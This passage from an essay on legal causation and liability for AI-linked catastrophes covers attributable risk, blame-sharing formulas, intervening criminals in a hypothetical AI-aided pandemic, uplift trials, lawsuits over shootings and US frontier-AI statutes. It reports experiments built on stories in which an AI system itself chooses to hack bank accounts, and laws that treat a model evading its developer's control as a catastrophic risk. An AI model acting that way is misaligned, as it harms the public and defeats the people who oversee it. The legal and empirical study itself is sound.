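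### When all anyone knows is the risk

All of these calculations require the full table of outcomes. For many catastrophes, experts can estimate only how much a factor raised the risk. Epidemiologists and climate scientists use the fraction of attributable risk, 1 − P0/P1, where P1 is the probability of the harm with the factor present and P0 is the probability without it. For a victim in the heatwave case, the AI failure's fraction is 1 − 100/300, or two thirds, which is the same as the chance that a correct forecast would have saved that person.

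Suppose the chance that someone starts a pandemic with an engineered virus is 1 per cent over some period, and that help from an AI model raises it to 1.5 per cent. The fraction of the risk attributable to the model is then 1 − 1/1.5, or one third. If the pandemic happens and no other evidence links it to the model, it would probably have happened anyway. The victims would fail the balance-of-probabilities test, which here requires the model to have more than doubled the risk.

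The formula does not include the number of deaths. If the pandemic would kill ten million people, the extra half a percentage point of risk amounts to 50,000 expected deaths, and the claim still fails. A claim over a model that raised the risk from one in a million to three in a million would pass, with a fraction of two thirds, although that model added only 1/2,500 as much risk. For low-probability catastrophes, this test can therefore spare the developers who added the most risk. Specific evidence, such as records of the attacker's conversations with the model, could still allow the first claim to succeed.

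The fraction is also only a minimum for the probability that the model was a but-for cause. Suppose the model enables attacks with a combined probability of 0.8 per cent but prevents others with a probability of 0.3 per cent, perhaps by helping laboratories to detect them. The risk still rises from 1 to 1.5 per cent, but the chance that a pandemic which did occur needed the model is 0.8/1.5, or 53 per cent, which is just enough for the claimants. Evidence that the model prevents some attacks, which developers might offer in its defence, would therefore help the claimants here.

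### Whether causation comes in degrees

Philosophers dispute whether such numbers measure anything real. Alex Kaiserman's *Cause and Context* (2016) takes a middle position. It argues that something either is a cause or is not, but that causes which jointly produce an effect can contribute to it to different extents. If Alice and Bob surround a tree together, it makes no sense to say that Alice surrounded it more than Bob did, but she may have contributed more to surrounding it.

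*Partial Liability* (Kaiserman, 2017) concludes from this that a defendant should be liable for a loss only to the degree that its wrongdoing contributed to causing it. The argument depends on seeing tort law as a way to correct injustices between people rather than to spread the cost of accidents. Applied strictly, the principle would leave the heatwave families without compensation for the weather's share of their losses. Kaiserman accepts that the theory would change the law in some respects, but this is a large change for the victims of a natural disaster that somebody's negligence made worse.

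Sartorio argues in *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees* that degrees of causal contribution are an illusion. There are at least two plausible ways to measure them: how close a cause came to being enough for the effect, and how close it came to being indispensable. Sartorio imagines a dish of black beans and cilantro. The beans are most of the dish, but any other beans would have done, whereas only cilantro gives the dish its taste. The two measures rank the ingredients differently, and nothing settles which contributed more overall. The same conflict arises when comparing causes across disasters. Each of the merged fires was enough to burn the house but was not needed, while the AI failure was needed for 200 deaths but could not have killed anyone alone. Sartorio is writing about the ethics of war, and concludes that the claim that civilians are less of a cause of an unjust war cannot justify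 treating them differently from soldiers.

Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, list several more measures, including how close in time a cause was to its effect. They think we can do without degrees of causation because we can always compare some other quantity instead. If ten litres of one person's toxic waste reach a lake and only a drop of another's does, we can say that the first person caused more pollution without adding that they were more of a cause. If one director loses a company a million dollars through mild carelessness and another loses it a hundred thousand through gross negligence, we can compare how negligent they were.

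This works well for the lake because the litres add up, but not for the 160 people who died only because everything went wrong together. Each factor was necessary for every one of those deaths, so none caused more of them than another. Comparing negligence may still show who deserves more blame. But the facts provide no purely causal way to divide the compensation for those deaths, so a court that wanted one would have to adopt a convention such as equal shares.

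Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026), in *Degrees of Token Causality*, defend degrees of causation on practical grounds. In experiments by O'Neill and colleagues, some participants were completely confident that something was a weak cause, which counts against critics' suggestion that people who rate something as "somewhat" a cause are expressing doubt about whether it was one. Ratings also follow stable patterns. If a prize requires both a six on a die and heads on a coin, people rate the six as more of a cause because it was less likely. If either is enough to win and both come up, they give the higher rating to the heads, which was more likely. These findings make it hard to dismiss graded judgements as noise, but they are evidence about how people think and cannot show that one measure is correct.

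Illari and colleagues reply that a measure can be useful without being the only one. Dozens of things may have contributed to a diabetic's low blood sugar, and the patient needs to know which of them to change. A regulator with money for only one repair to the grid could use the removal figures in the same way. It would fix the operator's procedures, because that would save 240 people and the other repair would save 200. Adding the two figures would overstate the benefit of making both repairs, which would save 280 people, not 440.

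Illari and colleagues nonetheless agree with the critics that degrees of causation cannot determine degrees of moral responsibility. So "the AI caused 30 per cent of the deaths" can have a definite meaning once someone has listed the contributors and stated the rule for dividing the deaths among them, but the percentage still doesn't determine how much blame the developer deserves.

### From contribution to blame

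Blame depends on what an agent knew or should have known. Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of blame as its expected degree of responsibility, given its beliefs before it acted. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. One rifle holds live bullets, the others hold blanks, and none of the marksmen knows which rifle has the live bullets. The marksman with the live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 for the death, and the others have 0. But if each thinks his own rifle is as likely as any other to hold them, all ten have degree of blame 1/10.

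Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, add the question of what else the agent could have done, and at what cost. To find how blameworthy an action is for an outcome, compare it with an alternative. Let δ be the amount by which the action made the outcome more likely than the alternative would have, or zero if it did not make it more likely. Then

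blameworthiness = δ × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

where N is a number larger than the cost of any available action. The larger N is, the less cost counts as an excuse. An alternative that costs no more than the action itself gives no excuse at all. The final score is the highest that any alternative produces.

Suppose the developer of the forecasting system skipped a test at extreme temperatures, and that this raised the chance of this summer's 300-death disaster from 1 per cent to 3 per cent, so δ is 0.02. If the test would have cost £2 million and we set N at £10 million, the developer's blameworthiness is 0.02 × 0.8, or 0.016.

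The probabilities can be those the developer should have believed, even if it believed others. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of a doctor who honestly thinks a drug is safe for a patient with a heart condition, but only because he was too lazy to read the warnings. His blame should be judged by the probabilities he would have believed if he had read them. By the same reasoning, a developer cannot reduce its blame by avoiding tests that would bring bad news.

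The definition also separates blame from intention. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted if the action made no difference to that outcome. A terrorist who uses a model to make a weapon intends the deaths and the model's developer does not, though both may be blameworthy for them.

The formula does not include how bad the outcome is, which is a serious limitation for catastrophes. The score can never exceed δ, so a developer that skipped a free test would still score only 0.02, whether it added a 2 per cent risk of mass death or of a trivial harm. The scores can rank developers who faced the same danger, but a low score does not mean that a 2 per cent risk of mass death is a minor matter.

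### Blame within a group

The definition also goes wrong when many agents cause a harm together. Friedenberg and Halpern imagine 100 fishermen on a lake where the fish will die out if ten or more fishermen overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, so each believes his own restraint would change almost nothing. They all overfish and the fish die out, but every fisherman's blameworthiness is close to zero. AI developers use the same reasoning when they say a rival would have released a similar model anyway, and if each is right about its rivals, the definition assigns almost no blame to any of them.

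Friedenberg and Halpern therefore start with the group. They estimate how much the group could have lowered the probability of the outcome by coordinating, then reduce its blame according to how hard coordinating would have been. A group of fishermen carries little blame for overfishing if they had no realistic way to agree, perhaps because they share no language, but much more if they could easily have agreed to fine anyone who overfished. AI developers' blame as a group would depend partly on how hard it would have been to agree on a safety standard or lobby for a law.

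The next step is to divide the group's blame among its members. Friedenberg and Halpern set three conditions. The shares must add up to the group's blame, and renaming the members must not change their shares. Finally, if a member adds at least as much to the blame of every possible subgroup in one situation as in another, that member's share must be at least as large in the first situation as in the second. An earlier theorem by Young implies that only the Shapley value meets all three conditions.

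In the example of the three factories on the river, no single factory could have saved the fish, so each has an individual blameworthiness of zero. Any two could have saved them by acting together, so if coordination is free, any pair has a group blameworthiness of 1, as do all three together. The Shapley value assigns each factory 1/3 of the blame.

A change in costs or beliefs can affect an individual's blame and the group's blame differently. In another example, a committee of seven needs four votes to pass a bill that everyone agrees is good, and five members vote against it. One of the five thought that each colleague had a 60 per cent chance of voting yes, that lobbying would raise those chances, and that changing her vote would cost her 2,000 units. The group's blame is 0.390 and hers is 0.073. If changing her vote would have cost only 500 units, the group's blame stays the same but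 hers rises to 0.120. If instead she thought lobbying was less effective, the group's blame falls to 0.317 but hers rises slightly to 0.079, because her vote matters more when the group has few other ways to pass the bill.

The philosopher David Cooper would reject the condition that the shares must add up to the whole. He compared collective responsibility to a stew, whose flavour comes from the combination and not in measurable amounts from each ingredient. On this view, a group can be to blame even if no one can say how much of the blame each member carries. The objection is strongest when the harm comes mainly from interaction between causes, as it does in a compound catastrophe. But it doesn't help a court or regulator that has to decide how much each party must pay.

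### What no method of sharing blame can do

A method for sharing blame also gives people reasons to behave well or badly. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, compared several methods for agents that work on a common task. They measure blame by how far each agent's conduct held the group back from the best result it could have achieved, without asking what the agent knew or what better conduct would have cost. This makes their "blame" closer to contribution than to moral blame. They proved that no method can have all four of these properties:

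- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the whole shortfall.
- **Symmetry:** agents who contribute equally get equal shares.
- **Invariance:** an agent whose better conduct would never have helped, whatever the others did, gets nothing.
- **Performance monotonicity:** an agent who changes its conduct in a way that leaves the result no worse, while everyone else carries on as before, doesn't get a larger share.

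The Shapley value has the first three and lacks the fourth, so it can assign a party a larger share after that party improves its conduct. Suppose, in the heatwave case, that the grid operator knows the forecasts are unreliable and adopts a crude precaution, cutting power to whole districts in turn without looking at the forecast. With this precaution, 280 people die whether the forecast is right or wrong. Since the forecast is wrong, the precaution saves 20 of the 300 people who would otherwise have died. But it also removes the benefit of a good forecast. If the forecast had been right, only 100 people would have died even with the operator's original error.

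| Method | Operator's share with original error | Operator's share with crude precaution | Total assigned with original error | Total assigned with crude precaution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal figures | 240 | 220 | 440 | 220 |
| Shapley value | 160 | 240 | 280 | 260 |
| Average participation | 126.7 | 116.7 | 240 | 160 |

The heatwave is treated as background, so the operator and the developer divide 280 deaths in the first situation and 260 in the second. The operator saves 20 lives in the second situation, but its Shapley share rises from 160 deaths to 240, while the developer's falls from 120 to 20. An operator that expected to pay according to these shares would pay less if it kept making the deadlier mistake.

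Using the removal figures rewards the improvement, but in the original case they add up to 440 deaths when there were only 280. They can also be too low. In a simulation with four agents, Triantafyllou and colleagues found that this method assigned no blame to anyone when at least two agents had to change their behaviour together to improve the result. It would also assign no blame to the three factories.

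Triantafyllou and colleagues propose average participation as a compromise. For every possible group of agents, the method takes the improvement the group could have made, divides it equally among the members whose conduct can matter, and then averages over all the groups. It never assigns more than the whole shortfall, and it satisfies a weaker form of performance monotonicity. However, it leaves 40 deaths unassigned in the original case and 100 after the precaution. If the shares determined how much each agent paid in compensation, the victims would not receive the money for those deaths.

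Triantafyllou and colleagues also considered how to assign blame when the agents' conduct is partly unknown. They propose that nobody should get more blame merely because the evidence is incomplete. They name this property after the jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. In their simulations, blame based on a best guess about each agent's conduct was typically too high for some agents. Giving each agent the lowest blame consistent with the evidence avoided this, but the total blame shrank as the uncertainty grew. Under that rule, a developer would benefit after a catastrophe from having kept poor logs, whereas English judges interpret the evidence against a defendant that should have kept better ones.

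## When another person's act comes between the developer and the harm

A developer whose system was a cause of a catastrophe may still escape liability if someone else's act came between the developer's conduct and the harm. Once a court has found that the defendant's carelessness was one of the causes, it asks whether the harm was closely enough connected to that carelessness. Lawyers call this legal cause or, in America, proximate cause. The answer depends mostly on whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have foreseen harm of this kind. The details and the number of victims need not have been foreseeable.

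An intervening act is a later act, by someone other than the defendant, that helps cause the harm. If it relieves the defendant of liability, it is a superseding cause, and English lawyers say it has broken the chain of causation. Most intervening acts do not break the chain. CLIC's *Legal causation*, a guide to Hong Kong law, gives the example of a woman who had to wear a neck brace because of the defendant's negligence. The brace blocked her view, she fell, and the defendant had to pay for the fall too. But someone who knows that an accident has weakened their leg, and then jumps down a flight of stairs, usually cannot recover damages for the new injury.

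### The pandemic case

Suppose a man with no laboratory training wants to start a pandemic. An AI company has released a model without properly testing its safeguards, and the model gives him help he could not have found elsewhere. A supplier sells him materials without checking who he is. He releases a pathogen. Hospitals warn the health authority, which waits three weeks before acting, and 50,000 people die. A prompt response would have limited the deaths to 2,000, and nobody would have died if the model had not helped him or if the supplier had done its usual checks.

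The developer's carelessness is a but-for cause of all 50,000 deaths. The developer's lawyers can argue that the attacker, the supplier or the health authority broke the chain of causation. The attacker meant to kill people, while the supplier and the authority were only careless, and courts treat deliberate and careless acts differently.

### Does a deliberate wrong break the chain?

The traditional argument for the developer has three premises:

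1. A person who acts freely and knows what they are doing starts a new chain of events.
2. The attacker released the pathogen freely and knew what he was doing.
3. Nobody is legally responsible for harm at the end of a chain that someone else started.

English judges have long reasoned this way. In *Weld-Blundell v Stephens* (1920), Lord Sumner said that a person at fault is not, in general, responsible for injury that a stranger deliberately chooses to inflict. Hart and Honoré later defended a version of this principle. The idea fits how people talk, since we say the murderer, not the shop that sold the knife, killed the victim. It also protects liberty. If everyone had to answer for what others might do with their products or advice, few could safely sell a chemistry textbook.

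The premise that the wrongdoer acted freely holds for the attacker, but it can fail for other users. In December 2025 the heirs of an 83-year-old Connecticut woman sued Microsoft and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over delusions that led a former tech worker into a murder-suicide (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025, *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’*). If a chatbot helped to produce the beliefs on which a killer acted, the killing looks less like an independent act and more like a result of the conversations.

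A person can be responsible for harm even when someone else chose to cause it. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house went out for wallpaper and left the door unlocked, although the owner had told him to lock it. A thief walked in and stole the owner's jewellery. The thief acted freely and deliberately, but the decorator still had to pay because the purpose of locking the door was to keep thieves out.

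The counter-rule generalizes from cases like the decorator's:

1. Conduct is careless because of the risks that a reasonable person would have reduced.
2. One of the risks that made it careless to release the model without testing its safeguards was that somebody would use it to make a biological weapon.
3. A careless person is responsible when one of the risks that made the conduct careless comes about, even through a crime.

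American law has adopted the principle in the third premise. Under the Second Restatement of Torts, an older edition of the summary discussed earlier, a third person's crime does not relieve a defendant of liability if the defendant was negligent because that crime was likely. This rule is hard to object to, because a duty to guard against burglars would be worthless if a burglary ended it.

The premise about why the release was careless is easier to attack, because it assumes the developer had a duty to protect strangers from its users' crimes. Unlike the decorator, who had an agreement with the householder, the developer has no relationship with the 50,000 victims, and courts are generally reluctant to make one person responsible for controlling another. The counter-rule therefore moves the dispute from causation to duty and breach, where the families must still show that a reasonable developer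 would have tested the safeguards.

The rule also applies only to harm from the risk that made the conduct careless. If the developer's only failing was to skip tests for biological weapons, and a user instead got help with a bank robbery, the robbery's victims could not base a claim on the missing tests.

### How foreseeable was the attacker?

California's standard jury instructions quote two tests for when a third party's act relieves a defendant of liability. For third-party conduct in general, Justia's *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense* cites a 1967 case in which the state's Supreme Court relieved a defendant only if both the intervening cause and its results were unforeseeable. For crimes, Justia's *CACI No. 433. Affirmative Defense* quotes a 1979 decision that is more favorable to defendants. It treats a crime as superseding unless the defendant could have foreseen that particular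 hazard and the victim belonged to a "foreseeable class". The developer would argue that everyone who can catch a disease is too broad a group to count as such a class.

Bombings are the nearest precedent. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, victims sued companies that had made the fertilizer in the bomb. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), a federal appeals court held that the bombers' crime was a supervening cause, partly because such a bomb was so difficult to build that few people could have done it. An AI model that gives novices real help weakens that reason because it enables more people to carry out the attack, and the more it helps them, the harder it is for its developer to call the attack unforeseeable.

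In 2003 a federal judge in New York took a broader view of foreseeability, refusing to dismiss claims over the attacks of 11 September 2001 against the airlines and Boeing, which had made the aircraft. The defendants argued nobody could have foreseen hijackers flying aircraft into buildings, but the judge held that a crash was a foreseeable hazard of careless screening and insecure cockpit doors. The ruling let the claims proceed but did not decide whether the defendants were liable.

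Developers have also written down that they foresee this kind of misuse. The *International AI Safety Report* noted that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule it out. A company that has published a plan for preventing a particular crime can hardly claim that it did not foresee the crime. Its better defence is that the plan was reasonable and a determined attacker got past it.

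### The supplier and the health authority

The supplier's failure gives the developer a weaker argument, because carelessness is among the most foreseeable human behaviours. Marshall Dennehey's *Hunt, et al. v. State of New York* summarizes a 2025 appeal about a crash at a junction that the state knew was dangerous and had not adequately fixed. The state blamed another driver. The court held that the state's negligence could still be a proximate cause if the driver's act was a normal or foreseeable consequence of the situation the state had created. The state remained 75 per cent liable.

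The supplier also failed to stop an existing danger rather than adding a new one. Under the Second Restatement, a third person's failure to prevent harm is not ordinarily a superseding cause, whether or not that person had a duty to act. An exception applies when responsibility has passed wholly to someone else. If the developer had noticed the attacker's conversations, sent them to the police and named the materials he was looking for, it could argue that preventing the attack had become the police's job.

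The developer might have relied on suppliers' checks when deciding how strong its own safeguards needed to be. Whether it was careless in choosing those safeguards depends partly on whether that reliance was reasonable. It would be reasonable if nearly all suppliers made the checks, and unreasonable if the developer knew that many did not.

The health authority's delay accounts for 48,000 of the 50,000 deaths, and far more money therefore depends on whether it breaks the chain of causation. The closest analogy is negligent medical treatment after an accident. In *Webb v Barclays Bank* (2001), an employee fell because of her employer's negligence, and a surgeon then negligently advised her to have the leg amputated. England's Court of Appeal held that the employer remained liable for the consequences of the amputation. A doctor's treatment breaks the chain only if it is so grossly negligent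 that it is a completely inappropriate response to the injury.

By that standard, a three-week delay probably does not end the developer's responsibility. Health authorities have been slow in past epidemics, and anyone assessing the danger of a pandemic has to assume some will be slow again. The result could be different if officials had knowingly hidden the outbreak to protect themselves, because that is a deliberate and much less ordinary wrong. Even then, the families could reply that governments have concealed epidemics before.

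Weaknesses in the response that existed before the developer released the model are not intervening acts. For example, the government might have closed its disease-surveillance laboratories five years earlier. Courts make a careless defendant pay for the full injury even if the victim was unusually fragile, such as a person with a thin skull. It's uncertain whether a court would extend this rule from a person's body to a country's health system, but it would be odd for a developer to owe less because the public was already vulnerable.

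The number of victims may be a bigger obstacle than any later failure. Most of the 50,000 caught the disease from someone other than the attacker. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), a worker allegedly caught Covid-19 on a building site and infected his wife. The California Supreme Court accepted that this was foreseeable, but held that employers owed no duty to their workers' households, largely because so many claims would burden employers, the courts and the public. A developer would cite the case, and the families could answer that the employer had only failed to contain a virus that was already widespread, whereas the developer helped to start the pandemic. I expect that judges who wanted to limit the developer's liability would hold that it owed these victims no duty, rather than that the chain of causation was broken.

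### What evidence of uplift would have to prove

The pandemic case simply assumes that the attacker would have failed without the model. In a real lawsuit that would be the hardest thing to prove. The families would need evidence of uplift, the increase in a person's abilities that comes from an AI model and not from other sources. Under the but-for test they would have to show that:

- the model gave the attacker help that he would not have got from the internet, books, other people or another company's model;
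- he used that help, and would probably have failed without it;
- the testing that the developer skipped would have led it to block the help.

Experiments on volunteers can help show that a model can give uplift, but only evidence about the attacker, such as his conversations with the model and his earlier failed attempts, can show that he received it. Evidence that the model would have refused if the developer had tested it properly has to come from the developer's engineers and records.

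The largest relevant experiment is a randomized trial by Hong and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). They recruited 153 novices to work in a real laboratory on tasks that together resemble part of the work of producing a virus. Of these, 77 could use AI models and 76 could use only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five (6.6 per cent) in the internet group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

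The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI help multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both no effect and a doubling. A claimant with only statistical evidence needs to show roughly a doubling, for the reasons given earlier about attributable risk.

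So the trial is good evidence against a very large effect from the models of mid-2025, but weak evidence about a moderate one. When only about one person in fifteen finishes the tasks unaided, a trial needs roughly 300 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. The volunteers were also novices working for a limited time, whereas an attacker might be more determined, have some training, or keep trying for a year.

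The results do not cover any current frontier models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. Developers' own assessments of newer models are more worrying. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological risk, which concerns existing weapons. In November 2026 it judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would give warning of a sudden jump in ability.

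A developer that treats its model as past a threshold is taking a precaution, and has not necessarily found that the model gives uplift. In court, a statement that the developer was treating the model this way would mainly be evidence that it foresaw the danger. The statement would not show that a particular attacker would have failed without the model.

### General-purpose models and users' violence

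The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce considers that the more general a model is, the less likely its developer is to be liable for misuse. This is reasonable, because someone who builds a tool for designing pathogens knows what its users want from it, whereas people use a general assistant for homework, tax returns and almost everything else. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), when it held that social media companies had not aided and abetted a terrorist attack merely by offering the attackers' organization the same services as everyone else.

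A model's generality is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. The most general models are also the most capable, and among hundreds of millions of users, a few will almost certainly try to hurt people. Generality does make each user's plans harder to predict, and it means that blunt restrictions block more legitimate work. Both points support finding that a developer took reasonable care, but they are weaker grounds for excusing a developer that could easily have blocked a narrow and very dangerous kind of help.

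American courts are now hearing claims that raise this question in cases with far fewer deaths. *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that 30 new suits had brought the total against OpenAI to more than 50 by September 2026. The new suits concern a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026, in which Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people, injured dozens and then killed herself. Victims and their families accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting her.

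OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the claims. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), OpenAI argues that it does not have the duty a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. California's Supreme Court created that duty in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). OpenAI also says ChatGPT refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

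The plaintiffs have better evidence of foreseeability than the families in the pandemic case would. IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a Chinese news report on the motion, cites earlier press reports that OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025 after she repeatedly described gun violence, and that its staff discussed calling the police but decided against it. It is harder for the plaintiffs to show what a warning, or different answers from ChatGPT, would have changed eight months later. OpenAI says Van Rootselaar's use of ChatGPT fell by more than 90 per cent after she complained about its newer versions and said she would use other AI tools.

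OpenAI makes a similar argument about a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company says it had no way of knowing the shooter's plans and no obligation to alert anyone. It has also relied on constitutional free speech protection, a defence that one victim's widow disputes, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

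The rulings so far leave the question of the intervening act open:

- In 2025 a judge in Florida refused to dismiss a suit against the chatbot company Character.AI over the suicide of a 14-year-old user, as Futurism reported. The person harmed there was the user, so the case doesn't test liability for violence against others.
- In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg let a federal suit over a murder-suicide continue. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* explains that OpenAI had wanted the court to defer to a similar case in a state court. Seeborg decided only that both could go ahead.
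- Shortly before the Tumbler Ridge motion became public in December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Corley ruled that most of the shooter's conversations could be made public too. She has yet to decide whether OpenAI owed her victims a duty.

If these cases reach California juries, they will probably not apply a strict but-for test. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal article, cites the state's 1991 decision that a negligent defendant must have been a "substantial factor" in the harm. Weigand's criticism of that phrase suggests that much would then depend on the jurors' own sense of what causes what.

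### How people assign causes when an AI is involved

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested that sense in five experiments with British and American participants. Everyone read a story in which a user and an AI system both contributed to the hacking of bank accounts, then rated how much each had caused the hacking and how much blame each deserved, on scales from 0 to 100.

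In the first experiment, with 50 participants, the user only told the AI to make money, and the AI chose to hack the accounts. Participants gave the AI an average of 80 as a cause and the user 42. The second experiment varied who decided what:

| Story | User as a cause | AI as a cause | Blame for user | Blame for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the AI to hack accounts | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
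| User asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| AI chooses both the aim and the hacking | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

The user who ordered the crime got higher ratings than the AI that carried it out. This fits Hart and Honoré's observation that people single out deliberate human acts. In a third experiment, the AI gave the order and a human did the hacking. Participants gave the human hacker an average causal rating of 84, compared with 62 for an AI that had followed the same order from a human. They apparently expected a person, but not a machine, to refuse.

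The fourth experiment is the most relevant to developers. In one version, the developer's tests had shown that the AI could attack banks, the company released it anyway to beat its competitors, and a malicious user ordered the attack. Participants blamed the user more than the developer, but they did not rate the user as significantly more of a cause, and they thought the developer was better able to foresee the outcome. In the other version, the developer had skipped the tests and the user meant no harm. Ratings of the developer for cause and blame did not differ significantly between the versions, so participants judged the company about as harshly for skipping the tests as for ignoring their results.

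These participants put most of the blame on the criminal but still treated the developer as a major cause. That is closer to the counter-rule than to the rule that a deliberate crime breaks the causal chain. Adding the developer to the story also lowered the user's ratings but left the AI's largely unchanged.

In the fifth experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned and a tool that acted. When the AI had chosen the hacking, this description lowered the user's average rating as a cause from 51 to 25, although the user had done the same thing. A lawyer may therefore be able to shift jurors' judgements by describing the same events with more participants. The experiments used online volunteers and a story about stolen money, and nobody had to reach a verdict or hear a judge's instructions, so the results are only suggestive about juries in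 a case with 50,000 deaths.

### The causal wording of American AI statutes

Legislators have faced the same problem when deciding which catastrophes a developer must guard against. They have to specify how closely the model and the harm must be connected, and how to treat cases where a human attacker's act comes between the two.

| Text | Required connection to the harm | Rule for a human attacker |
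|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | "caused or materially enabled" | None |
| Earlier draft of New York's RAISE Act | "caused or materially enabled" | Developer made the harm "substantially easier or more likely" |
| RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | "caused or materially enabled" | Substantial factor, foreseeable as a probable consequence, and reasonably preventable |
| California SB 53 (2025) | "materially contribute" | None |
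| RAISE Act as amended in 2026 | "materially contribute" | None |

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling such a harm. The state's Attorney General could have sued for penalties and damages, including punitive damages. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

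An earlier draft published by the New York State Senate in effect required only uplift, meaning that the developer's activities had made it substantially easier or more likely for the attacker to inflict the harm. The version that passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), replaced this test with a clause on harm by "an intervening human actor". Such harm would count only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the attacker's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the harm.

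The word "probable" could have defeated the clause's purpose. In the pandemic case, the developer should have foreseen that someone might misuse its model, but the chance that any given model leads to a pandemic is small. Read literally, the clause would not have covered the harm, because the attack was not a probable consequence of the release, though a court might have read the word more loosely. Ordinary negligence law avoids this problem because a small chance of an enormous harm can be reason enough to take precautions.

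The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced the whole 2025 text, including the clause, with one modelled on California's SB 53. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026 and that they take effect on 1 January 2027.

Both laws now define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The definition covers the pandemic case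 without a separate rule for attackers, because giving help implies that somebody receives it. It does not cover the heatwave case, even if more than 50 people die, because a bad demand forecast is not a crime or an escape from control.

AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), an archived copy of the law, contains two exclusions that bear on causation and a third for lawful federal activity. The first covers information that the public can already get "in a substantially similar form" without using a foundation model, meaning a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model. This is a rough uplift test. A developer cannot qualify for the exclusion by showing that rival foundation models give the same answers. The exclusion also does not clearly cover advice in which a model uses public facts to diagnose a particular novice's mistakes, because that advice may not exist anywhere else.

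The exclusion for harm from a model combined with other software applies only if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". Since the main definition already requires a material contribution, the exclusion appears to have no effect. SB 1047's version had more effect because it depended on whether the model had contributed to the other software's ability to cause the harm.

In California and New York, the definition of catastrophic risk determines what large developers must assess, describe in a published safety framework and report to the state, not who compensates the victims. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, and must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They can be penalized for failing to publish or report, making misleading statements or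 breaking their own framework. Penalties are capped at $1 million per violation in California, and in New York at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In the pandemic case, a $1 million penalty for one violation would come to $20 per death, and a developer that had followed its framework and filed its reports would owe nothing under either law.

Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties. New York's law states that it creates no private right of action, and it lets a developer argue that another person, entity or factor was responsible. Victims must rely on the ordinary law of negligence or product liability, which both laws leave in place. The published frameworks could help victims in those suits, because a developer that has described in writing how someone might use its model to cause a pandemic will struggle to persuade a court that it could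 not have foreseen one.

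## How courts divide liability among several wrongdoers

When a court holds two or more parties liable for the same catastrophe, it must decide how much of the victims' loss each one pays. The rule it applies matters most when one of them has no money. A developer that was 10 per cent at fault for a $1 billion loss might owe $100 million under one rule and the full $1 billion under another.

### Acting together

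People who commit a wrong together are each liable for all of it, so a getaway driver can owe the victims of a robbery as much as the robber does. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) summarizes the American rule, which comes from the Second Restatement. A person is liable for harm done by another if the two followed a common design, if the person substantially assisted or encouraged the other's breach of duty, or if the person substantially assisted the harm while breaching a duty of their own.

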